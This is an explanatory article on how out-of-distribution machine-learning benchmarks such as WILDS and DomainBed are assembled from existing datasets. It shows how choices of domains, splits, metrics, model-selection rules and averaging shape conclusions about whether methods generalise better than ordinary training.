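# How out-of-distribution benchmarks are built from existing datasets, and how their construction shapes conclusions about generalisation

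## What an out-of-distribution benchmark is and how one is put together

An out-of-distribution benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model performs on data that differ systematically from its training data. Researchers ordinarily test a model by shuffling one collection of examples, training on most of it and testing on the rest, so that training and test examples resemble each other. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the makers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers evenly across training and test images and so discarded information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. Builders of out-of-distribution benchmarks try to keep that information, mostly by taking datasets that other people collected for other purposes and dividing them again by source.

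Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built one of the ten out-of-distribution datasets in *WILDS* by cutting slides of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals into small patches, each labelled for whether it contains tumour. They trained a classifier on three hospitals, tuned it on a fourth and tested it on the fifth, which they chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Average accuracy was 93.2% on unseen patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the fifth. The slides came from an earlier competition, Camelyon17, whose organisers had put all five hospitals in both the training and test sets, so the original split could not have shown this drop.

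Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, and recent models still detect these differences. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images. A nearest-neighbour rule using only the networks' features identified the hospital a Camelyon patch came from with a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00. This information causes errors when it correlates with the label. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, a classifier can learn the stain instead of the tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traced errors in cancer-type classification to confusion with images of other classes from the same centre. In the WILDS version of Camelyon, however, every hospital has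 equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so knowing the hospital gives no clue to the label. The 23-point drop must therefore have another cause, most likely the change in appearance itself. Keeping the hospitals' natural proportions would have produced a different test from the same slides.

### Distributions, domains and kinds of shift

In this field, a distribution is the joint probability P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y, meaning how often each kind of input occurs with each label. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as one such distribution. In practice, a domain is a group of examples from one source or condition, such as a single hospital, camera, drawing style or original dataset.

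Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they follow the same joint distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, writes the OOD condition as P<sub>train</sub>(X, Y) ≠ P<sub>test</sub>(X, Y). Whether a test set is OOD therefore depends on the training set. For example, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, an older robustness test, are no longer OOD for models trained on huge web collections, which already contain blurred and badly compressed pictures.

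The inequality can hold for several reasons, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the usual names for them:

- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. A new hospital uses a darker stain, but a pathologist would still give each patch the same label.
- Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. A referral centre sees more cancer than a screening clinic, though tumours look alike in both.
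- Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Two hospitals draw the line between a borderline growth and a tumour in different places, so identical patches carry different labels.

Two newer terms describe shifts by their features. Diversity shift means that the test data contain features absent from the training data, and correlation shift means that features found in both are related to the label differently in each.

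Real pairs of datasets seldom differ by only one kind of shift. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) pairs two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert for training and ChestX-ray14, from other hospitals, for testing. It describes this pairing as isolating sampling bias, but it also lists marked differences in disease prevalence, view position and image contrast. A difference in prevalence is label shift and a difference in contrast is covariate shift, so a fall in accuracy between the two collections cannot be attributed to either without further work. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally, for agents that learn by trial and error, that the label "OOD" does not specify which mechanism changed.

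### One mixture, two problems

Koh and colleagues describe training and test data as two mixtures of the same domains. Write $P_d$ for the distribution of domain d and $q_d$ for the share of the data that comes from it. Then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The two sums differ only in their weights. In the tumour case, three hospitals have positive weight in training and the other two have zero, while in testing the fifth hospital has all the weight.

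In domain generalisation, the training and test data share no domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. Some datasets combine the two. For example, a satellite-image dataset can hold out later years, which are new domains, and also measure performance separately on the regions of the world, all of which occur in training.

The two problems differ in what the training data can guarantee. A model's expected loss on a mixture of domains is the weighted average $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d$, where $R_d$ is its loss on domain d. This average can't exceed the model's loss on its worst domain, and equals it when all the test data comes from that domain. So under subpopulation shift, a model with a low loss on every group has a low loss however the groups are reweighted, and benchmarks of this type usually score the worst group. Suppose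 a model is right on 98% of a group that makes up 95% of the data, and on 60% of the remaining group. Its accuracy is 96.1% on the original mix, 79% on an even mix and 60% on the smaller group alone.

Domain generalisation has no such bound. The relevant loss is measured on a distribution with zero training weight, and nothing in the formula relates it to the other losses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), whose paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced the image test suite DomainBed, conclude that anyone working on the problem must assume that training and test domains share some regularity. Each algorithm assumes a different regularity, and nobody can test the assumption in advance.

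### ERM and the methods it competes with

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It picks the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where f is the model and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. ERM pools all domains and ignores where an example came from, so a hospital counts in proportion to the number of patches it supplies. It is the standard baseline, and three other methods appear beside it again and again.

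CORAL adds a penalty when the statistics of a network's internal features differ between domains. The original version, *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016), matched only the feature covariances of labelled training data and unlabelled data from the test domain. Benchmarks for domain generalisation use a later version that matches means and covariances across the training domains. The classification loss has to stay in the objective, because a network could otherwise bring the penalty to zero by mapping every image to the same point.

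Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, is a method for learning features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The best weight to give a green background then differs between the countries, but a cow's shape is an equally good clue in both, so IRM favours shape. The practical version penalises the slope of each domain's loss at a fixed classifier, because that slope is zero in any domain where the classifier is optimal.

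Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the largest group loss, $\max_g R_g$, and so trains directly for the worst case derived above. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this can bring no improvement when a large network fits every training example, because the training loss is then close to zero in all groups. On a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, ERM fell to 37.8% and Group DRO rose to 86.7%. The measured benefit of Group DRO can thus depend on the weight penalty, a setting unrelated to groups.

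### The decisions in an assembly

Benchmark builders make at least eight decisions to get from existing datasets to a published ranking, roughly in the order below. Each can change the conclusion.

1. Choose the source datasets. Koh and colleagues kept datasets on which a standard model lost a good deal of performance and left out real shifts that caused no appreciable drop. The large drops across their collection are therefore no evidence that shifts usually do harm.

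2. Align the label sets. Two datasets rarely use the same list of classes, so the builder keeps the shared classes and merges or drops the rest. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across domains, notes that many results rest on pairs with stable label sets and predictable changes in appearance, where methods that align features do well. Those methods could lose their lead if unfamiliar classes stayed in the test.

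3. Declare what a domain is. Researchers have used the angle of a rotated digit, the speaker of a recording and the product category of a review. Some use whole datasets, and the gaps can be enormous: Zhou and colleagues recount an early experiment in which a person classifier scored 99.6% on its own dataset, Caltech101, and 11.8% on another, LabelMe. Other boundaries are faint. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured the distances between the domains of standard benchmarks and found them poorly separated. Methods also differ in how far they rely on the declared boundaries. When *Rethinking domain generalization in medical image segmentation* (2025) trained two methods on shuffled domain labels, one proved more sensitive to the false labels than the other, so a new set of labels on the same images could reorder a ranking.

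4. Split the domains. A common rule is leave-one-domain-out, in which training uses all domains but one and testing uses the one left out. The WILDS tumour task has a single fixed split instead. ERM scored 84.9% on the fourth hospital, the one for tuning, against 70.3% on the fifth. Had the two hospitals changed places, the drop would probably have looked much smaller, although some of the difference comes from the tuning itself.

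5. Choose the ID comparison. The 93.2% and the 70.3% come from different patches, so the fifth hospital might simply be harder. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Against this reference the shift costs about 12 points instead of 23, though one slide is a small dose and 82.9% probably understates what a model could reach with more of the hospital's data.

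6. Choose the metric. On wildlife photographs from unseen camera traps, Group DRO had an average accuracy of 72.7% and ERM 71.6%, a tie given the spread between runs. On macro F1, a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, Group DRO had 23.9 and ERM 31.0. The choice of metric decides between a tie and a clear defeat.

7. Fix model selection, the rule for choosing hyperparameters and training checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three rules. The first validates on spare examples from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain resembles them. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, which assumes that all domains are draws from one larger population. The third, oracle selection, uses examples from the test domain, and they do not accept it as valid benchmarking. On Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits in which the link between colour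 and label changes across domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% under the first rule. Under oracle selection IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%, so the rule alone decides whether IRM helps.

8. Combine the scores. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared methods for data that mix video, sound, text or sensor signals. One of them, MBCD, came first on kitchen videos with sound, with 64.87% against 59.78% for ERM, and last on motor faults, with 69.14% against 69.90%. An average of the two results puts MBCD two points ahead of ERM and hides the loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns against ranking by averages alone, but adds that the usual image datasets, with four or six domains each, are too small for a meaningful comparison of the worst cases.

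### Two claims that need different evidence

Researchers use the finished benchmark to support one of two easily confused claims, either that a model generalises or that a method generalises better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A claim about a model concerns a particular trained network and its absolute performance in places like those where it will be used. The test domains have to represent those places and be new relative to everything the network has seen. A test on one hospital samples only one such place. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* sketches a more demanding design, in which a builder draws 100 American hospitals at random, trains on their data and only then makes a statement about how often the system will work in the country's other hospitals. Results can also vary between training runs of the same model. Koh and colleagues trained their tumour classifier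 ten times with different random seeds, and accuracy on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so a good result for one run is weak evidence about the next.

The claim about a method compares it with other methods, so artificial domains are enough to test it, but ERM must get the same architecture, data and tuning effort as its rivals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms under these conditions and found that none beat ERM's average over seven image datasets by more than one point, whichever selection rule they used. They took this as a sign that earlier comparisons had used weak baselines, not as a refutation of the other methods. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) still describes domain generalisation algorithms as often failing to beat ERM consistently, and attributes this to theories that assume many varied domains.

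After training 7,402 networks on six existing datasets, Dong and colleagues similarly concluded in 2026 that specialised methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. Their results vary more than this suggests. In sentiment analysis, where each of three datasets serves as a domain, the best method beats ERM by less than one point. On motor faults, the best method reaches 78.23% against ERM's 69.90%, which is more than a marginal gain. They also report that an "oracle" for the motor data, a network trained directly on the test domain, reaches 99.87% (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the word only for selection). The best method therefore clearly improves on ERM on the motor data, but it still misclassifies more than one test sample in five.

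## DomainBed: seven image datasets and one average

By 2020, papers on domain generalisation had become hard to compare because each used its own datasets, network and tuning procedure, and some did not report how the hyperparameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to address this. The software suite trains every method with the same code on seven image classification datasets and reports each method's average accuracy over the seven. They found that no method beat ERM by more than one point on this average, so the result depends on what the average includes.

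### Where the domains come from

All seven datasets already existed, and their domains have different origins. The last column of the table below shows ERM's accuracy on the hardest and the easiest test domain of each dataset, from the July 2020 version of the paper.

| Dataset | What separates the domains | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM, hardest and easiest domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
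| Colored MNIST | link between colour and label | 3 | 70,000 | 2 | 10.0 and 73.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | angle of the digit | 6 | 70,000 | 10 | 95.6 and 99.1 |
| VLCS | photo collection | 4 | 10,729 | 5 | 63.3 and 97.6 |
| PACS | drawing style | 4 | 9,991 | 7 | 77.9 and 97.8 |
| Office-Home | type of picture | 4 | 15,588 | 65 | 53.4 and 77.3 |
| Terra Incognita | location of a wildlife camera | 4 | 24,788 | 10 | 37.6 and 57.9 |
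| DomainNet | drawing style | 6 | 586,575 | 345 | 12.8 and 60.6 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pooled each dataset's original training, validation and test images and split them again at random within each domain, keeping only the domain labels from the original designs. They also fixed a flaw in Rotated MNIST. The usual version rotated the same 1,000 digits to make every domain, so a network had already seen each test digit at another angle. DomainBed instead divides all 70,000 digits among the six angles. The new version is so easy that it doesn't separate the methods. All nine score between 97.9% and 98.1% when tuned on the training domains, yet the dataset still makes up a seventh of the average.

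### Four photo collections as four domains

VLCS takes its name from PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09, four collections of photographs made for research on object recognition. Each collection serves as one domain, and all four share the same five object classes. The domains differ because separate groups gathered, framed and labelled the pictures, not because anyone designed a shift between them.

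The idea goes back to Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who argued in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) that image datasets meant to represent the same visual world each have a recognisable bias, and that classifiers trained on one do worse on another. They meant this as a criticism of the datasets, but others soon treated it as a training problem, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recount in their literature review. Khosla, Torralba, Efros and others (2012) trained a linear classifier for each dataset as the sum of a shared part and a dataset-specific correction, $w_d = w + \Delta_d$, and used only the shared part $w$ on new data. Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013), whom Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit with VLCS, learned a similarity measure under which each image's neighbours belong to its own class but come from every training dataset.

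Papers credit VLCS to different sources. *SHED* (2026) attributes it to Torralba and Efros, while *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) attributes it to the 2017 paper that introduced PACS.

Because nobody designed the shift, VLCS scores are hard to interpret. ERM reaches 97.6% when Caltech101 is the test domain and 63.3% when LabelMe is. Caltech101 might be close to the other three collections, or its pictures might be easy to classify, and DomainBed's results include no in-distribution reference for distinguishing these explanations. The direction of the test also matters. In an early experiment that Zhou and colleagues recount, a person classifier trained on Caltech101 alone scored 11.8% on LabelMe, while the 97.6% on Caltech101 came from a network trained on LabelMe and two other collections. The networks and tasks differ, so the two numbers are not strictly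 comparable, but they make it doubtful that a pair of datasets has a single "distance" that a benchmark could measure.

### Drawing styles and a colour that changes sides

PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, so the differences between its domains are easy to see. A sketch has no colour and little texture, so a network that relied on either must use shape instead. People may not need this ability in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic domains.

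Colored MNIST changes the relation between picture and label from one domain to the next. In this two-class task, the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour (red or blue) agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the third. A network that uses shape alone can therefore reach 75% accuracy in every domain, while one that uses colour does better in the first two and fails in the third.

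ERM's three scores follow almost directly from these percentages. When the first domain is the test domain, the network trains on the second and third, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 10% of the time. Pooled, the agreement is 45%, close to chance, so shape predicts the label better and ERM scores 72.7%. With the second domain held out, colour agrees exactly half the time in the pooled training data, and ERM scores 73.2%. With the third held out, colour agrees 85% of the time in training, so ERM learns colour and scores 10.0%. Pooling happens to cancel the link between colour and label in the first two cases, while in the third the link reverses at test time. The dataset's overall score of 52.0% is the mean of the three scores and is not close to any of them.

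According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets where the domain affects the true relation between image and label. In the other six, the domain mostly changes how the pictures look.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

DomainBed always tests on one domain that was left out of training. PACS therefore requires four experiments, each with a different style as the test domain, and its score is the mean of the four results. Before each test, the experimenter has to choose one network from many candidates.

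Suppose a dataset has domains A, B, C and D, and D is the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly split each domain into a large part with 80% of the images and a small part with 20%. They draw 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and choose among them by one of three rules. Under all three rules, the reported score is the chosen network's accuracy on the large part of D.

1. Training-domain validation. Train a network with each setting on the large parts of A, B and C. Keep the one with the highest accuracy on their three small parts taken together. This assumes that the network that does best on new images from familiar domains will also do best on D. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theoretical bound in its support, under which test error is at most the training-domain error plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. When the domains are far apart, the bound promises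 little.

2. Leave-one-domain-out validation. For each setting, train three networks, one on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. Score each on the training domain it has not seen and average the three scores. Take the setting with the highest average and train a new network with it on A, B and C together. The rule treats all four domains as draws from one larger population, so that success on a missing C predicts success on D. It also judges each setting by networks with two training domains, although the final network has three.

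3. Test-domain validation, the oracle. Train as under the first rule, but keep the network with the highest accuracy on the small part of D. To limit the use of test data, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz look at D only once per setting, after a fixed number of training steps. The result can be too high, because the choice uses test data, or too low, because 20 looks cover few settings.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is easily confused with leave-one-domain-out testing. Testing holds D out of training under every validation rule, and leave-one-domain-out validation holds out a second domain as well. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues avoid choosing between validation rules by reserving a whole domain for tuning, such as the fourth hospital in the tumour task. This is hard to do when a dataset has only four domains.

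### What the comparison found

The study tested nine methods with 20 hyperparameter settings each and ran the whole experiment three times. This required 540 networks for every choice of training domains, and 45,900 in all. Each run used newly drawn settings, starting weights and data splits, so the error bars include luck in the hyperparameter search, which papers in this field had often ignored.

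ERM averaged 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. The best competitor beat it by 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 points respectively. ERM beat the best previously published average on all four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with the literature. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%.

These figures come from the July 2020 version. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 has fourteen methods and 58,000 networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask readers to use the latest version. ERM's averages are slightly lower in the ICLR version, at 66.6%, 63.2% and 68.7%, and two of the claims need qualification.

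The first claim is that ERM beats the published results. A new competitor, RSC, had meanwhile achieved a published score of 87.8% on PACS, against ERM's 85.5%, so in the later version Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that ERM wins on average over four datasets, by 81.9% to 81.6%. When they ran RSC in DomainBed, it scored 85.2% on PACS. The 2.6-point difference between the two RSC results is larger than most differences between methods.

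The second is that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. The 2021 results contradict this, since CORAL averages 65.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 1.8 points above ERM. Its largest gain is on Terra Incognita, where scores vary a good deal between repetitions, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. They nevertheless recommend CORAL alongside ERM. It is more accurate to say that no method is clearly better than ERM.

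The size of the network mattered more than the method. Many earlier papers had used ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, while DomainBed uses the 50-layer version on all datasets except the digits. On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, going from 18 to 50 layers raised ERM's average from 58.0% to 63.3%. A new method that contributed nothing would therefore have seemed to gain more than five points if it was tested on the larger network and compared with old results from the smaller one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also attribute ERM's strength to the fact that most of the competing methods become similar to ERM when the search sets their extra penalty close to zero.

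The suite is harder to rerun exactly than its design suggests. Frikha, Krompaß and Tresp (2021), in *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption*, noticed that the published code and random seeds produced different hyperparameter settings from those used for the published results. They reran the strongest competing methods instead of relying only on the published numbers.

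### One digit dataset moves the average

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also concluded that the selection rule matters, and that training-domain validation does better than leave-one-domain-out validation across multiple datasets and methods. In the 2020 version, ERM's average accuracy is 67.0% with training-domain validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation, a drop of 3.2 points. About four fifths of that drop comes from one synthetic dataset, Colored MNIST, where accuracy falls from 52.0% to 34.2%. The average over the other six datasets falls by 0.8 points, from 69.5% to 68.7%.

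The reason probably lies in how the validation rule works with only three domains. When the second domain is held out for testing, the training domains are the first and the third, where colour agrees with the label 90% and 10% of the time. The rule trains a network on one of these and scores it on the other. A network that learns its single training domain well learns colour, and then scores about 10% on the other domain, while a network that learns nothing scores 50%. The rule therefore favours settings that barely learn, although the settings it rejects would have been harmless or even good with both domains in the training data. ERM's scores fit this account, falling from 72.7% and 73.2% to 46.0% and 46.6%, close to guessing, on the first two test domains and staying at 10.0% on the third.

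The result is weaker in the later version, where ERM drops 3.4 points with Colored MNIST and 1.5 without it (from 69.1% to 67.6%). Most of that 1.5-point drop comes from Terra Incognita and PACS. The selection rule seems to have some effect on natural images, but it is considerably smaller than the gap between the two headline averages.

Removing the dataset also reorders the methods. These are averages from the 2020 version:

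| Rule and method | All seven datasets (%) | Without Colored MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-domain-out validation, ERM | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation, MMD | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Oracle, ERM | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Oracle, IRM | 69.2 | 68.9 |

MMD, which like CORAL makes features from different domains statistically similar, is the best of the nine methods in the first comparison but slightly worse than ERM when Colored MNIST is excluded. Excluding it also moves IRM from 0.3 points ahead of ERM to 1.8 points behind. Colored MNIST is still a reasonable test, since it is the one dataset in the suite on which IRM's assumption holds by design. But giving it one seventh of the weight makes the average an odd measure, because a gain of seven points on Colored MNIST alone counts as much as a gain of one point on every dataset.

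A single dataset can just as easily lower a method's average. Under training-domain validation, MMD's average fell from 66.8% in the 2020 version to 63.3% in the 2021 version, the lowest of the fourteen methods. About two thirds of the fall comes from DomainNet, where MMD's accuracy dropped from 39.4% to 23.4%. The second figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, which suggests that some runs failed. Most of the rest comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy dropped from 49.3% to 42.2%.

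### What four to six domains can support

DomainBed's error bars measure how much results vary across repeats of the experiment on the same domains. ERM, for example, scores 77.4% on VLCS with a standard error of 0.3, but its accuracy on the four collections in VLCS ranges from 63.3% to 97.6%. More repeats would shrink the standard error without showing how well ERM would do on a fifth collection.

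A user who worries about rare failures wants to know about the bad end of that range. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, make this precise. They treat domains as random draws from a population, so that a model's loss R varies from one domain to the next, and define the α-quantile as the smallest t for which

$$\Pr(R \le t) \ge \alpha.$$

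At α = 0.9, the model's loss is at or below this value on nine domains out of ten. They prove that an estimate from the available domains approaches the true quantile as the number of domains grows, and note that a tight guarantee requires many domains.

DomainBed's datasets have three, four or six domains each. If domains were independent draws from a population, the chance that at least one of n falls in the worst tenth would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 34% for four domains and 47% for six. A 95% chance would take 29 domains. With four, even the worst observed score would probably come from outside that tenth. Eastwood and colleagues smooth the observed losses into a continuous curve that extends past the largest one, but the curve's shape beyond that point depends on the smoothing rule.

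Another difficulty is that leave-one-domain-out testing gives each network only one unseen domain. The four accuracies on PACS come from four different networks, each trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, so no network has a distribution of scores from which to compute a quantile. A per-domain average can also hide groups of images on which models with better ID accuracy do worse, and adding more domains would not reveal these groups.

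When two methods are compared on only a few datasets, even a large and consistent difference can be statistically insignificant. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with a method that rescales a network's features during training. They trained 384 networks on four of the DomainBed datasets, each with four domains. ERM scored higher on all four datasets, by 1.0, 0.8, 1.7 and 3.0 points, but they do not claim that it is better. Their test assumes that if neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2⁴ = 16 equally likely patterns of signs. Two of these patterns have all four signs alike, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the differences are. The test would need at least six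 datasets to reach that threshold, with a smallest possible p-value of 2/64 = 0.031.

Counting each combination of random seed and test domain as a separate observation would have given Gupta and Sethi 16 observations per dataset and much smaller p-values. They decline to do this because four runs on the same camera location still test only one location. A less strict calculation, which assumes that the four differences are normally distributed, does favour ERM, but its 95% interval of 0.04 to 3.17 points barely excludes zero. ERM is probably better than this particular method, but four datasets are too few to establish that without such an assumption.

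### The suite in 2026

Researchers still test new methods on DomainBed's datasets, though seldom on all seven. *SHED* calls five of them standard: PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these except VLCS, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses only PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. A "DomainBed average" therefore depends on which datasets are included. The same 2021 results for ERM average 66.6% over all seven datasets, 63.3% over the five in *SHED*, 59.8% over Nguyen and colleagues' four, and 76.5% over PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. All three selections omit Colored MNIST, which stops one synthetic dataset from dominating the average but removes the suite's only test of a correlation that reverses between domains.

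Training-domain validation has become the usual selection rule. Nguyen and colleagues, *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) and *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) all use it, and the last of these sets aside 20% of each training domain for validation. Gupta and Sethi use a close variant that averages the accuracy over the training domains. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) saves 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs and compares ways of picking one without using the test domain. The choice of checkpoint matters about as much as the choice of method. In Gupta and Sethi's experiments, picking a checkpoint by validation accuracy gained 0.97 points on average over taking the last one.

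Papers that use the same selection rule can still have baselines that aren't comparable. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* copies its PACS baselines from the 2021 DomainBed paper and runs only its own method. Gupta and Sethi reran ERM with newer pretrained weights and got 70.2% on Office-Home, compared with 66.5% in the 2021 paper. A method that used the newer weights but was compared with the older baseline could claim a 3.7-point gain that ERM also gets. Reruns can also disagree. On their four datasets, Nguyen and colleagues list ERM with ResNet-50 at 59.8%, the same average as in the 2021 results, but CORAL at 58.1% instead of 61.0%. CORAL therefore scores higher than ERM in the 2021 paper and lower in theirs, on the same datasets and under the same selection rule.

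Some recent methods report gains well above one point. Nguyen and colleagues' method divides the work among several small expert networks and aligns features only between domains that an expert serves. It averages 66.2%, against 61.9% for ERM on the same pretrained backbone. Part of the gain comes from the architecture. On PACS, ERM scores 86.2%, the expert architecture with ordinary training 89.1% and the full method 90.9%, so the new training objective accounts for 1.8 of the 4.7 points. Even 1.8 points is more than any method gained over ERM on PACS in the DomainBed papers, so the 2020 conclusion about nine methods does not necessarily apply to later ones.

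A method's apparent gain also depends on which parts of the network it can change. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on its three datasets when the pretrained network is frozen. When its method and the baselines could adjust the whole network, and the PACS photos were the test domain, its method no longer led, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. The paper attributes this to the photos' resemblance to ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, which left little room for improvement.

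## WILDS: ten datasets from different sciences

DomainBed contains only image datasets, and some of its shifts are unlikely in practice. Koh and colleagues built WILDS to cover shifts that occur when models are deployed, and they worked with specialists in each field. The July 2021 version has ten datasets, which include photographs, molecules, product reviews and computer code.

Besides requiring that a standard model lose a good deal of performance, Koh and colleagues required the split and the metric to reflect a real use. The training data also had to come from several labelled domains, so that a method had some chance of learning what stays the same across them.

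### Ten definitions of a domain

Numbers in brackets count the domains.

| Dataset | Input and prediction | Domain | Type of shift | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | wildlife photo; species | camera trap (323) | domain generalisation | ResNet-50 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue patch; tumour or not | hospital (5) | domain generalisation | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells; which of 1,139 genetic treatments they received | experimental batch (51) | domain generalisation | ResNet-50 |
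| OGB-MolPCBA | molecule; results of 128 biological tests | scaffold (120,084) | domain generalisation | graph network |
| GlobalWheat | field photo; boxes around wheat heads | photo session (47) | domain generalisation | Faster R-CNN |
| CivilComments | online comment; toxic or not | identity mentioned and label (16) | subpopulation shift | DistilBERT |
| FMoW | satellite image; one of 62 land uses | year and world region (16 × 5) | hybrid | DenseNet-121 |
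| PovertyMap | satellite image; wealth index | country, urban or rural (23 × 2) | hybrid | ResNet-18 |
| Amazon | product review; one to five stars | reviewer (over 2,500) | hybrid | DistilBERT |
| Py150 | Python code; next token | code repository (8,421) | hybrid | CodeGPT |

Domains in WILDS vary widely in size. A hospital in Camelyon17 supplies tens of thousands of patches, while a camera trap supplies anywhere from 1 to 8,494 photos. A scaffold, a cluster of molecules with similar structure, has exactly one molecule in the test set and an average of 7.8 in the training set. That is too few for CORAL to estimate a domain's feature statistics reliably.

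WILDS chooses each dataset's metric to suit its application. Ecologists care most about rare species, so iWildCam uses macro F1. Programmers mostly use autocompletion for the names of classes and methods, so WILDS scores Py150 models only on those and leaves out punctuation, which would otherwise dominate the average.

Koh and colleagues changed most of the datasets, some substantially. The original Py150 split its 150,000 files without regard to repository, while the WILDS version tests on repositories absent from the training set. The WILDS training set also includes every repository from CodeSearchNet, the collection used to pretrain CodeGPT, so none of the test repositories were in the pretraining data either.

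The top entrants in an earlier public competition on RxRx1 classified the same test batches almost perfectly, yet ERM reaches only 29.9% in WILDS. Koh and colleagues attribute this gap to several differences: they kept three of the six colour channels and a smaller crop of each image, used a network that needs less compute, scored each image separately, and withheld the labels of the control samples, which the best competitors had used for extra training. Competitors could also exploit the appearance of most treatments only once per experiment. The 29.9% therefore reflects these restrictions as well as the difficulty of a new batch.

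### New domains, new proportions or both

The distinction between domain generalisation and subpopulation shift depends on whether a test domain occurs in training, but this criterion works poorly when the domain occurs there very rarely. Suppose one hospital supplies 20 of 300,000 training patches and all of the test patches. This is formally subpopulation shift but close to domain generalisation in practice, because a network can memorise 20 patches and learn almost nothing general about the hospital. Koh and colleagues mention such rare domains as a reason some problems fit neither category cleanly.

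FMoW is a hybrid for another reason, which is that its test images come from new years but from the same five world regions as the training images. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is the accuracy in the worst region. On held-out images from the training years, ERM classified 69.1% of the African images correctly, more than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On the later images, its accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 59% in each of the other regions.

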